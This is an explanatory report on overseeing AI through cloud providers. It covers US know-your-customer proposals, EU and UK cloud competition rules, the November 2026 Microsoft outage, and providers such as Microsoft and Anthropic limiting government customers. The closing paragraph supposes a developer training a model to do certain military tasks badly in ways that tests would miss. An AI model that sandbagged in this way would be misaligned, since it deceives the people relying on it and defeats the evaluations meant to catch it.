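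### The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024

The US government's own plan was much broader. Its draft rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), combined two presidential orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021 to make it harder for foreign hackers to rent American servers anonymously. President Biden's order of October 2023 added a requirement to report foreigners who train large AI models. Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

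Every US company that rents out servers, storage or networks would have had to collect its customers' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. It would also have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and of foreigners who controlled a customer or owned at least 25 per cent of it. Commerce left out national identity numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome. Providers would have had to keep the records for two years after a customer last used or closed the account, and tell Commerce each year how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer.

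Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have needed similar programmes. If a US provider received evidence that a reseller did not have one, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

Providers would have had to report a training run if they knew that a rental could allow a foreign customer to train a large model with abilities useful for cyber attacks. "Knowledge" included being aware of a high probability of this and deliberately avoiding the facts. The report would have stated that the run existed and given the customer's contact and payment details. Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions that would make a model reportable, which could include the amount of training compute.

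The commerce secretary could also have banned or restricted the accounts of foreigners who used American servers for attacks, or of customers from a country where many people did so. Alan Estevez, the official in charge, said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) that the rule put foreign hackers "on notice". Providers that broke the rule would have faced civil or criminal penalties.

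The identity checks would have applied to rentals of any size, so someone in Portugal renting one small server for a blog would have been checked, just like a laboratory renting 100,000 chips. The proposal did not cover the foreign subsidiaries of US providers. It covered only services on which customers can run software of their choice, so a foreigner sending prompts to a hosted model such as GPT-4 would apparently not have had to prove their identity.

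When Commerce consulted companies in 2021, some doubted that identity checks would stop skilled hackers, and others expected to lose customers to foreign competitors. These objections apply mainly to the checks on ordinary servers, because renting a very large AI cluster is harder to hide and fewer companies can offer a replacement.

### The rules now in force

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) reports that Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. This removed the basis for the reports on training runs and for the specific duties of foreign resellers. The identity checks rest mainly on Trump's own 2021 order, so Commerce could still adopt them. In March 2025, the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, listed the proposal as not yet enacted. Commerce does not appear to have completed or formally withdrawn it since.

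Export controls did not fill the gap at first. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* observed in 2025 that no US export control would restrict renting cloud infrastructure once Commerce rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS has a know-your-customer form, but the law firm Miller & Chevalier describes it as part of a January 2025 rule on makers of advanced chips, not cloud companies.

In February 2026 BIS sent the White House budget office a draft replacement for parts of the AI Diffusion Rule to review, then withdrew it in March (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026). The draft would have required US approval to export AI chips to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, objected to how Commerce had dropped the old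 rule, finding that the department's announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule under the law that lets Congress review new regulations. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect.

BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access requires data centres to look into who owns their customers. It is the closest thing to a customer check now in force, but it does not require providers to report training runs. The Cloud Security Act would leave reports of suspected misuse voluntary.

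| | Egan and Heim's proposal | Commerce's 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers to check | Those near or above a compute threshold | All foreign customers | Large users of AI chips, to find owners in China, Macau or embargoed countries |
| What the government learns | High-risk customers | Large training runs by foreigners | What companies disclose in licence applications |
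| Checks on American developers | Yes, above the threshold | Basic details only | Only as far as needed to rule out restricted owners |
| Status in December 2026 | Not adopted | Not in force | In force |

The main gap in both government schemes is that they don't cover American developers. Biden's order had required these developers to report their large training runs, but it did not specify how anyone would check the reports. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to identify large domestic customers too, so that the government could compare the providers' information with the developers' reports.

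### Constitutional limits and encryption

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. It does not usually apply to a company that searches its customers' files for its own purposes, but a company that the law compels to search may count as the government's agent. Lu draws a comparison with US law on images of child abuse, which requires online platforms to report such images if they find them but does not require them to search. Several appeals courts have therefore held that platforms that search voluntarily are not government agents.

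Lu concludes that the 2024 proposal would have passed this test, because it required providers to report what they knew but not to scan customers' work. This is plausible but not certain, because the draft also included penalties if a provider "should know" of a reportable transaction, which would have pushed cautious providers towards monitoring customers more closely.

Fourth Amendment protection also depends on the type of information. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that people have no constitutional privacy right in the telephone numbers they dial, because they give those numbers to the phone company. Lu expects courts to treat chip-hours and billing records the same way. A customer's encrypted training data is more like the contents of a locked briefcase, and Lu argues that the Fourth Amendment should protect it. Courts have not settled the question. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued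 that encrypting a text is no different from writing it in a foreign language, which has never created a constitutional privacy right.

The First Amendment's protection of free speech limits what the government can make a company say. Courts generally allow a duty to disclose business facts if they are uncontroversial and the duty is not too burdensome. A report that a customer used 50,000 chips for two months would probably qualify. A report that a customer's model could help hackers requires a judgement, and Lu thinks courts might examine it more strictly. Lu criticises the 2024 proposal for defining models by their capabilities without explaining how providers should assess those capabilities. But the draft also said that Commerce would publish technical conditions, and if these had consisted of a compute threshold, providers would not have needed to assess capabilities.

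Requiring providers to break encryption would face the greatest legal difficulty. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer "confidential computing", in which special hardware keeps data unreadable to the provider even while the chips are processing it. Lu argues that forcing a provider to write software that defeats this protection would be unconstitutional, because code can count as speech. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted its help unlocking an attacker's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone by other means, so the court never decided the question.

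Encryption does not hide how many chips a customer rents or how much power they draw, so a scheme based on those figures can work without access to the data. Lu's recommendations and Heim and colleagues' technical analysis both go roughly this far. From these figures, the government can learn how large a training run is, but not how dangerous the model will be. Confidential computing might eventually narrow that gap by letting a customer prove one fact, such as having run a safety test, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues caution that nobody has fully tested this under commercial conditions.

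### Privacy and foreign customers

Even a scheme that never accesses training data collects personal information. Egan and Heim's list includes the home addresses and identity document numbers of company owners, which a breach could expose. Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme concerns a small number of large companies, and that data protection law mainly protects individuals. Their argument is reasonable for chip-hours, which describe a company's activity, but weaker for owners' personal details. It also does not apply to the 2024 proposal, which would have covered every foreigner who rented a server.

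Reports to the US government about European customers would be especially contentious. The EU's Court of Justice has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the customer's own government, which would then share some information with the United States. This would ease the legal conflict, but only if that government ran a similar scheme and was willing to cooperate.

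Customers could also move to countries with fewer checks. Egan and Heim propose common international standards, modelled on those of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering and lists countries that fail to apply them. Heim and colleagues add that the United States could sell advanced chips only to countries that sign up to these standards. This would be a powerful incentive while the United States and its allies control the production of the best chips, but it could reduce American chipmakers' sales.

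### Work spread over several providers

A single provider can add up what a customer uses across its own data centres, but it does not see what the customer rents from other providers. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the speed of a customer's cluster as well as its total use, because a customer with 100,000 chips stands out even if it keeps them for only a few days.

They also argue that a well-chosen threshold makes splitting impractical. Each new generation of models has usually needed about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the compute used for current models, a developer would have to divide its next training run among more than ten providers, and few providers have enough chips. This would hinder a developer trying to overtake the leaders, but one that only wants to match them needs far fewer providers, and better training methods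 reduce the compute it needs.

Providers could find more of these cases by comparing their customer lists, but US antitrust law restricts what competitors may share. The antitrust authorities have said that well-designed exchanges of information about cyber threats are unlikely to cause problems, and Egan and Heim want similar guidance for compute. Cryptographic methods let two providers find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. These methods will miss a customer that uses a different company name with each provider, so they depend on providers checking carefully who owns each customer.

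### Developers that own their data centres

Google and Meta run AI models in their own data centres, so customer checks do not cover that work. Egan and Heim suggest that such companies should monitor their own use and keep the same records they would keep for customers, though the government would probably need new legal authority to require this. Heim and colleagues also argue that a company should not be able to avoid the rules by calling its use internal. However, companies that report on themselves have a reason to leave things out.

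Providers that invest in developers have a similar conflict of interest. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft has a close partnership with OpenAI. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 shows that a provider may report a problem even when it stands to lose money, but Amazon's researchers found that problem by testing the model, not by monitoring the chips.

Heim and colleagues propose outside checks for these cases, including rewards or protection for whistleblowers, licences for providers, spot checks and a register of advanced chip sales. Biden's order also required owners to report the existence and location of any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, the combined speed of 100,000 of the chips in the example above. The duty applied whether owners rented the cluster out or used it themselves, but it lost its legal basis when Trump revoked the order.

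Know-your-customer rules cannot solve this problem, because they depend on the customer and the provider having separate interests. They are most useful for finding developers the government does not already know about. For the largest companies, the government needs reports from data centre owners and a way to check those reports, such as site inspections.

### Compute used after training

Egan and Heim designed their threshold for the development of models and left inference for later work. Since then, developers have put much more compute into improving models after their initial training and into running them longer on each answer. A threshold for the initial training run doesn't count either use. It also fails to catch a customer that downloads a strong model and adapts it, because someone else did most of the computing.

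The patterns of training and inference are also becoming harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, a common way to improve a trained model, the model produces many answers and the training program adjusts the model's weights according to how good the answers are. Much of this work is inference, even though its purpose is training, so a test that relies on the difference between the two may give the wrong result.

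Providers could count all operations, much as BIS's November rule covers both training and inference, but this would also catch large services that train nothing. A chatbot running on 10,000 chips at 40 per cent utilisation passes 10²⁶ FLOP after the same 289 days as a training run. The provider can see that the service is large, but the company running the chatbot is better placed to see whether anyone is misusing it.

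## Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds under competition law, and the November 2026 outage

Checking customers through compute providers is easier when a few companies rent out most of the chips, but competition authorities see that concentration as a problem. On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated Amazon and Microsoft as "gatekeepers" for their cloud services, AWS and Microsoft Azure, which gives them special duties under the EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022. Less than a month earlier, a fault at Microsoft had interrupted email and other office services, including an AI assistant, in at least 74 countries.

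### Market shares

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon received 26 per cent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent, according to figures from the market analysts Synergy Research Group reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Accounts of the EU's decision often give 28, 21 and 14 per cent, which CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* lists as the first-quarter figures.

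Together the three companies hold 61 per cent. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put their share at 63 per cent a year earlier and 61 per cent in 2023. Their combined share has hardly changed in three years, although quarterly spending grew from $68 billion to $168 billion. Over the past year Google gained three percentage points and Amazon lost three, even though Amazon's cloud revenue rose by 39 per cent.

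Two AI developers have also entered Synergy's top ten: SpaceX, which now owns xAI, with 3 per cent, and Anthropic with 2 per cent. These shares measure what customers spend, not who owns the chips. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, so some of the spending counted as Anthropic's pays for work on Amazon's machines. Ownership of compute may therefore be more concentrated than customer spending.

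World shares also don't show regional differences. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the major US providers held 65 per cent of the European market in 2024 and European companies held 15 per cent.

### Why customers stay

The company that built the insurance claims tool, which uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, might also keep its records in a database that only Amazon offers and control staff access with Amazon's own system. Microsoft and Google sell services that do the same jobs but take different commands. To leave Amazon, the company would have to rewrite and test much of the tool, retrain its engineers and move the records while insurers were still using them. The move might take a year without adding any feature that customers would notice.

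Transfer fees add to the cost, because cloud companies usually charge customers for moving data out, though not for moving it in. At 5 cents a gigabyte, moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) would cost $50,000. Amazon, Google and Microsoft began waiving these fees in 2024 for customers who leave altogether, but a customer that divides its work between two clouds still pays when data moves from one to the other. The fees therefore mainly discourage customers from using two providers at once, which is the arrangement that best protects them against an outage.

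Software licences, by contrast, can influence which cloud a customer chooses in the first place. Many businesses depend on Microsoft's Windows Server operating system and its SQL Server database. Microsoft's terms can make these products more expensive to run on Amazon's or Google's cloud than on Azure, so a competitor with cheaper servers may still lose the sale.

AI gives customers another reason to stay with their current cloud provider. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) called the two companies' AI tools and partnerships "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". It also found that AWS and Azure appeared to keep much of the new demand that AI creates. A customer whose records are already on AWS can add a model from Bedrock under the same contract, bill and access controls, while using a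 model from elsewhere requires a new supplier review and another route for confidential data.

What customers build around a model, such as filters, test results and connections to other software, often ties them to a cloud more than the model itself does. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. But a bank that pays to adapt a closed model through one cloud can't take the adapted weights elsewhere, because it never receives them.

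### The UK investigation

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated these questions for almost two years and reported in July 2025. It put Amazon's and Microsoft's shares of UK spending on rented infrastructure at 30 to 40 per cent each, and found that fewer than 1 per cent of customers changed provider in a year. Low switching alone is weak evidence of a competition problem, since satisfied customers also stay. The CMA based its case on the obstacles it found, which were technical differences between clouds, transfer fees and Microsoft's licensing terms. It did not find that discounts for committing to a certain level of spending harmed competition.

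DCD's *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation* reported that Amazon and Microsoft would face further investigations into whether they had "strategic market status". Under a 2024 law, this status applies to companies with substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity. The CMA can designate a company only after a separate investigation, which normally takes up to nine months. It can then set rules for the company's conduct and fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking them.

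The 2025 report imposed no remedies. It recommended that the CMA prioritise the new investigations early in 2026, so any binding change for customers depended on a second procedure that would examine many of the same issues. The advantage of this route is that the CMA can write rules for a particular company, including rules on Microsoft's licences, whereas the EU's Digital Markets Act gives every gatekeeper the same list of duties, most of which lawmakers wrote with app stores, social networks and online marketplaces in mind.

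### Why the EU's thresholds missed cloud services

The Digital Markets Act applies to "core platform services", which have included cloud computing from the start. A company must normally notify the Commission when it passes thresholds for size and use. The size test is annual EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of €75 billion in the last year. Amazon and Microsoft passed the size test long ago and were already gatekeepers for other services.

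The second test requires a company to have had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years. Individual users are hard to count because cloud companies sell mostly through contracts with businesses, according to a Bloomberg report that Kirkwood cites. The Act's annex also counts only end users who pay to use the cloud service. Someone who buys shoes from a shop hosted on AWS depends on Amazon's servers but pays the shop. A cloud company can therefore support services used by most Europeans and still have too few countable users to meet the test.

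A related problem arose with ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, because only users of its search features counted towards the threshold. In both cases the number measured one kind of contact with the service and left out much of the dependence on it.

The Commission can also designate a company that falls below the thresholds if an investigation shows that it has a significant impact on the EU market, is an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and holds an entrenched and durable position. It opened investigations of AWS and Azure on 18 November 2025, and a third into whether the Act's duties suit cloud services. The Dutch competition authority, ACM, took part through a joint team. On 25 June 2026 the Commission sent both companies its preliminary findings, and on 8 December it designated them. The procedure took over a year, compared with 45 working days after an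 ordinary notification.

The Commission's reasons, as summarised in the Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026), were that AWS and Azure are the EU's two largest clouds and have led the market for nearly two decades. In the Commission's view, their size and range can make customers dependent, proprietary features make it hard to leave, and heavy investment in AI reinforces both effects.

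Amazon called the decision wrong in fact and law and said it would appeal (Zhang and Zhang, 2026, *欧盟将两美企列为首批云计算服务“守门人”企业*). Microsoft objected that the Commission had ignored the growing power of Google's cloud and AI products, and that this could distort competition. Market figures partly support Microsoft, since Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year while Microsoft's worldwide share fell by a point. But the test under the Act is whether a position is entrenched, and fast recent growth is weaker evidence of that than two decades of leading the market. Excluding Google also doesn't make it easier for customers to switch away from Azure. Microsoft's objection is a better argument for investigating Google next than for releasing Microsoft.

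### What the two companies must change by June 2027

Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply. Zhang and Zhang report that fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover for a breach and 20 per cent for a repeated breach. Kirkwood identifies two provisions that apply fairly directly to cloud services.

Article 6(6) forbids a gatekeeper from using technical or other means to restrict users' ability to switch between applications and services they reach through its platform. Kirkwood suggests that the article could help unbundle the software a cloud company sells alongside its servers. For instance, an Azure customer could invoke it if Microsoft made it needlessly difficult to replace a Microsoft database with a competitor's, or to swap one AI model for another. But the article does not oblige Microsoft to offer every competitor's model on Azure.

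Article 6(9) requires a gatekeeper to give end users, free of charge, effective means to move the data they have provided or generated, including continuous, real-time access. The maker of the claims tool could use this access to keep an up-to-date copy of its records with a second provider until it was ready to switch, instead of halting the service for one large transfer.

The wording may limit who benefits, because the Act distinguishes end users from business users, who use a platform to supply goods or services to others. A hospital that keeps its internal records on Azure looks like an end user. The maker of the claims tool sells a service to insurers, so it looks like a business user and might have to rely on Article 6(10). That article gives business users access to data from their use of the platform but is less explicit about moving it. Amazon and Microsoft could avoid the dispute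 by offering everyone the same tools.

If a bank has adapted a closed model through Bedrock, its training examples, prompts and saved answers are probably data that it provided or generated. The adapted weights are harder to classify because they reflect the bank's examples but also contain most of what the original developer built. Handing them over would give away the model. The bank will probably be able to take its examples and pay to adapt another model. It is also unclear whether Bedrock counts as part of the cloud service, since the Act defines cloud computing as access to shared computing resources and Bedrock's customers buy a model's answers.

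Other duties are a poor fit. The ban on favouring one's own products, which Zhang and Zhang mention, mainly concerns rankings such as search results, and the main duty to make systems work together concerns operating systems and virtual assistants. Neither Article 6(6) nor Article 6(9) clearly covers the price of a Microsoft licence on a competitor's cloud. The Commission's third investigation could lead it to update the list. The Act allows 18 months for this investigation, until May 2027, so Amazon and Microsoft may be completing their changes when the Commission proposes new ones.

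A separate law, the EU's Data Act, already applies to cloud providers of every size. It gives customers a right to switch and bans all switching charges from 12 January 2027. Providers may still charge their actual costs for moving data between two clouds used in parallel. GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026) notes that the fee deadline addresses only part of a migration and that moving the application remains the hard part. The two laws should make it cheap to move the claims tool's records, but the company will still have to pay its engineers to rewrite the software.

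### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, users around the world began to lose access to Microsoft 365, a package of online office software. Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours* (2026) reported disruption at businesses, hospitals, courts and airlines. Kirkwood also lists schools, police and government services, and says the outage ended on 14 November.

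In its incident report, Microsoft (2026) traced the failure to a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers of Exchange Online, its email service. These servers route users' requests to the right system. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a July update introduced the defect, which existed only in the configuration that Exchange Online used.

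Three ordinary events then coincided. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of available servers, Microsoft had shifted traffic from its Teams meeting service to the same gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft says its systems would normally have coped with all three at once. Under the extra load, the defect made servers stop responding, and the system automatically sent their traffic to other servers, which spread the overload. Kelly (2026) wrote in *Microsoft 365 outage* that the bug had appeared before. If so, better maintenance might have prevented the outage.

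The affected services included Exchange Online, Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive for files, Defender for security, and Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that works with a customer's emails and documents. Microsoft did not report any failure of the AI models or the chips that run them. Windows Central's *"We are deeply sorry" Microsoft apologizes for major outage* reports that the company denied that AI had caused the problem. A fault in the ordinary software around a hosted model can therefore make the model unavailable.

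Azure is not on the list. The outage is good evidence of how many institutions depend on Microsoft, and people have cited it in support of the EU's decision, but the Commission designated Azure, not Microsoft 365. The new duties would not have prevented the fault, and they don't directly help a hospital keep a second email system ready.

The Amazon outage of 20 October 2025 began differently, with a fault in the automated system that manages internet addresses for one of Amazon's databases. The fault made the database unreachable in northern Virginia, Amazon's oldest and most heavily used region. Customers far away relied on other Amazon services that needed the database. The disruption lasted about 15 hours and affected banks, games, the messaging service Signal and the AI search engine Perplexity.

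| | Amazon, October 2025 | Microsoft, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Faulty address records for a database | A hidden Windows defect in email gateways |
| Duration | About 15 hours | More than 24 hours |
| What failed | Cloud services that other companies build on | Finished office software |
| AI services affected | Perplexity, among others | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Main kind of concentration | By site, in one region | By company, in shared software |

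The right precaution depends on the kind of concentration. A customer could have reduced its exposure to the Amazon fault by keeping a working copy in another region, even one of Amazon's, provided the copy did not depend on Virginia. The Microsoft fault was a defect in software that all the servers ran, so moving them to other buildings would not have removed it. To protect against that kind of fault, a customer needs a second company's product ready before the first one fails. Protecting AI services would also require spare chips, which are expensive to keep idle.

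Using two cloud companies may not prevent an interruption if both sell the same model. When the US Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft all lost access to it at the same time. To keep its service running, a business has to test another developer's model in advance, and its prompts and safeguards may not work as well with the replacement.

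### Supervising cloud companies as critical suppliers

Competition law may give customers other cloud companies to choose from, but it doesn't require any of them to keep their systems working. Financial regulators faced this problem early, because they could inspect a bank closely and still know little about the cloud company that ran its payments.

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, assess whether they rely too heavily on one supplier, and plan how they would leave a supplier of important services. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities also designate suppliers that are critical to the whole financial sector. Their first list, published on the day the Commission opened its cloud investigations, named 19 companies, including the European cloud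 businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

One of the three authorities leads oversight of each designated supplier. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes, and it can impose daily penalties on a supplier that withholds information. After an outage like Microsoft's, it could ask when engineers first saw the defect and why they had not removed it. It cannot force a supplier to follow its recommendations, but it can announce publicly that the supplier has refused. As a last resort, national financial supervisors can make banks suspend or end their use of the supplier.

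The UK has a similar system under a 2023 law. The Treasury designates critical suppliers to the financial sector, and the Bank of England and the financial regulators set and enforce the rules, including requirements for testing and incident reporting. For the wider economy, the government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025. As introduced, it would extend existing security rules to large data centres and to companies that manage other firms' IT, and let regulators designate critical suppliers. Companies would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and give a fuller report within 72 hours.

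| Rules | Companies covered | What authorities can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets Act | Gatekeepers | Compliance reports and documents on request | Anti-competitive practices |
| DORA | Suppliers critical to EU finance | Documents, premises and systems | Banks' use of a supplier, as a last resort |
| UK rules for finance | Suppliers the Treasury designates | Tests, incidents and documents | A supplier's services to financial firms |
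| UK bill, as introduced | Large data centres, IT managers and designated suppliers | Serious incidents and security measures | Unsafe practices, through orders and fines |

All four approaches depend on how important the supplier is, not on what the AI it hosts can do. DORA's first list of designated suppliers included neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. A bank that buys Claude through Amazon's Bedrock therefore has a designated supplier, but a bank that buys it directly from Anthropic does not. The second bank must still manage the contract under DORA's general rules. As banks move more work to hosted models, the authorities will have reason to add model developers to the list.

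The power to make banks leave a supplier is also hard to use. If thousands of firms depend on Azure, a sudden order to leave could cause the disruption supervisors want to prevent.

### Many suppliers or few

Competition policy aims to increase the number of suppliers, while resilience policy aims to ensure that customers can survive the loss of one. The Open Markets Institute's *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services* combines the two aims. The group, which campaigns against monopolies, welcomed the Commission's preliminary findings as good for Europe's competitiveness, resilience and sovereignty, and accused Amazon and Microsoft of locking in customers and shutting out competitors. But adding suppliers doesn't necessarily make a system more resilient, because several may share a building and small companies may have less money for security.

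Overseeing AI through compute providers, by contrast, is easier when there are few of them, because a developer can hide a large training run by splitting it among many.

Portability rules could make this worse, because cheaper transfers help customers avoid scrutiny as well as find lower prices. A developer questioned about its use of chips could move its data to a provider that asks fewer questions, and the new provider would see only what happened after the move. The remedy is to apply the same checks to every provider that rents out large clusters, just as a new bank must still identify a customer who switches to it, and to let authorities combine the providers' records.

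Portability also makes oversight stronger. An authority will hesitate to restrict a cloud company if hospitals and banks have nowhere else to go, and the company knows this. Supervisors could use DORA's last resort more credibly if banks had working copies of their systems elsewhere. Portability would also help when a provider has to suspend a customer, because a wrongly suspended business would lose less if it could resume work on another cloud.

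The rules also matter least for developers training leading models, the customers most relevant to AI oversight. A business with a few terabytes of records can move them and find ordinary servers almost anywhere. A model developer with a right to its data still needs another cluster large enough for training, and scarce capacity will limit such moves more than transfer fees do.

Gatekeeper status would therefore be a poor way to decide which companies must check their customers. The size of the clusters a company can rent out matters more for these checks than its share of the cloud market. The EU's list of gatekeepers for cloud services omits Google, which trains leading models and rents out chips. It also omits CoreWeave, which has only 2 per cent of worldwide cloud spending but specialises in large clusters of AI chips.

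## Providers that limit service to governments: Microsoft in Israel and Anthropic with the Pentagon

A company that hosts data or AI models can also cut off a customer, even a government, because it objects to what the customer is doing. In September 2025 Microsoft ended some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after reports of mass surveillance. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for two purposes, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Both companies relied on their terms of use, the conditions a customer accepts when it buys a service.

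### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation reporting that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls. The unit had collected the calls through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank (Dawn, *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review*, 2025).

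Microsoft had already investigated its work for the Israeli defence ministry after earlier press reports and complaints from employees. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of staff, examined documents and hired an outside firm, and had found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms or used its technology to harm people. The ministry bought software, cloud services and AI services such as translation under a standard commercial contract, whose terms required human oversight of AI and prohibited using the services to inflict harm.

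Microsoft also acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers or see into the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied.

Microsoft did not look at the ministry's data, even though it was on Azure. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that Microsoft had respected the customer's privacy and examined only its own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages. These records showed that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's report. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

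As with rented chips, billing records show how much storage a customer uses, but not whether the files are phone calls. Microsoft could have checked the same kinds of records in May, but without a specific allegation it would have had little reason to find a large storage bill suspicious.

Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including some storage and AI services. Smith did not name the products. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued. The company acted under its contract, without an order from a court or regulator.

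By then Unit 8200 had probably moved the recordings out of the Netherlands. Sources told the Guardian that the unit appeared to have done so within days of the August article, according to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon Web Services. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the Guardian's questions, so it is unclear whether Amazon received it.

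Microsoft acted seven weeks after the article. An immediate suspension might have kept the recordings in place for investigators, but Microsoft would have had to lock a military customer out of its own files based on a newspaper report. The delay made the decision fairer but less effective. The unit lost a supplier and some AI tools but apparently kept the recordings.

Microsoft also relied on other people to detect a breach of its terms. Reporters found the evidence, and employees kept pressuring the company. The New Arab reported that a dozen employees had been fired or arrested after protests over the company's work for Israel.

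### Anthropic's two limits

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The best account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts neither side disputed.

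Anthropic allowed military users to do more than ordinary customers, including carrying out offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon knew about these limits when it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million.

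In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote the existing rules.

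The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or treat it as indispensable and use the Defense Production Act, a law on essential supplies, to make it provide Claude without the limits.

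Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal supply chain risk designation followed on 3 March. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), the government had never applied it to an American company. The Pentagon then told its staff to remove Claude from all its systems within 180 days.

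The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The California case concerned section 3252, a 2010 provision on military purchases. The other concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, can review designations under that law.

### Who can change or stop the model

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Whether a developer can do that depends on where the model runs.

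If Claude runs on Anthropic's own servers, the company can change or withdraw it at any time, as it did after the export order of June 2026.

Claude Gov works differently, in that Anthropic delivers a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its contractors. The Pentagon and the cloud companies test each model before approving it. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, Anthropic cannot then see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov has a filter that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the filter cannot block anything.

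The ban on mass surveillance was therefore only a promise in a contract. If the Pentagon had broken it, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a contractor or the press, as Microsoft did.

| Where the model runs | Who installs a new version | Who can restrict or disable it | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers | The developer | The developer, at any time | Prompts and answers, as far as the contract allows |
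| A government cloud run by another company | The cloud company or a contractor, after the agency approves it | The agency and the cloud company | In Claude Gov's case, no prompts or risk scores |
| The customer's own machines | The customer | The customer | Nothing, unless the customer shares it |

In all three arrangements, the developer still trains the next version. Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model to replace the old one. It could train that model to refuse certain military tasks or, in the worst case, to do them badly in ways that tests would miss. A customer can protect itself by keeping the old version, but will fall behind as better models appear.

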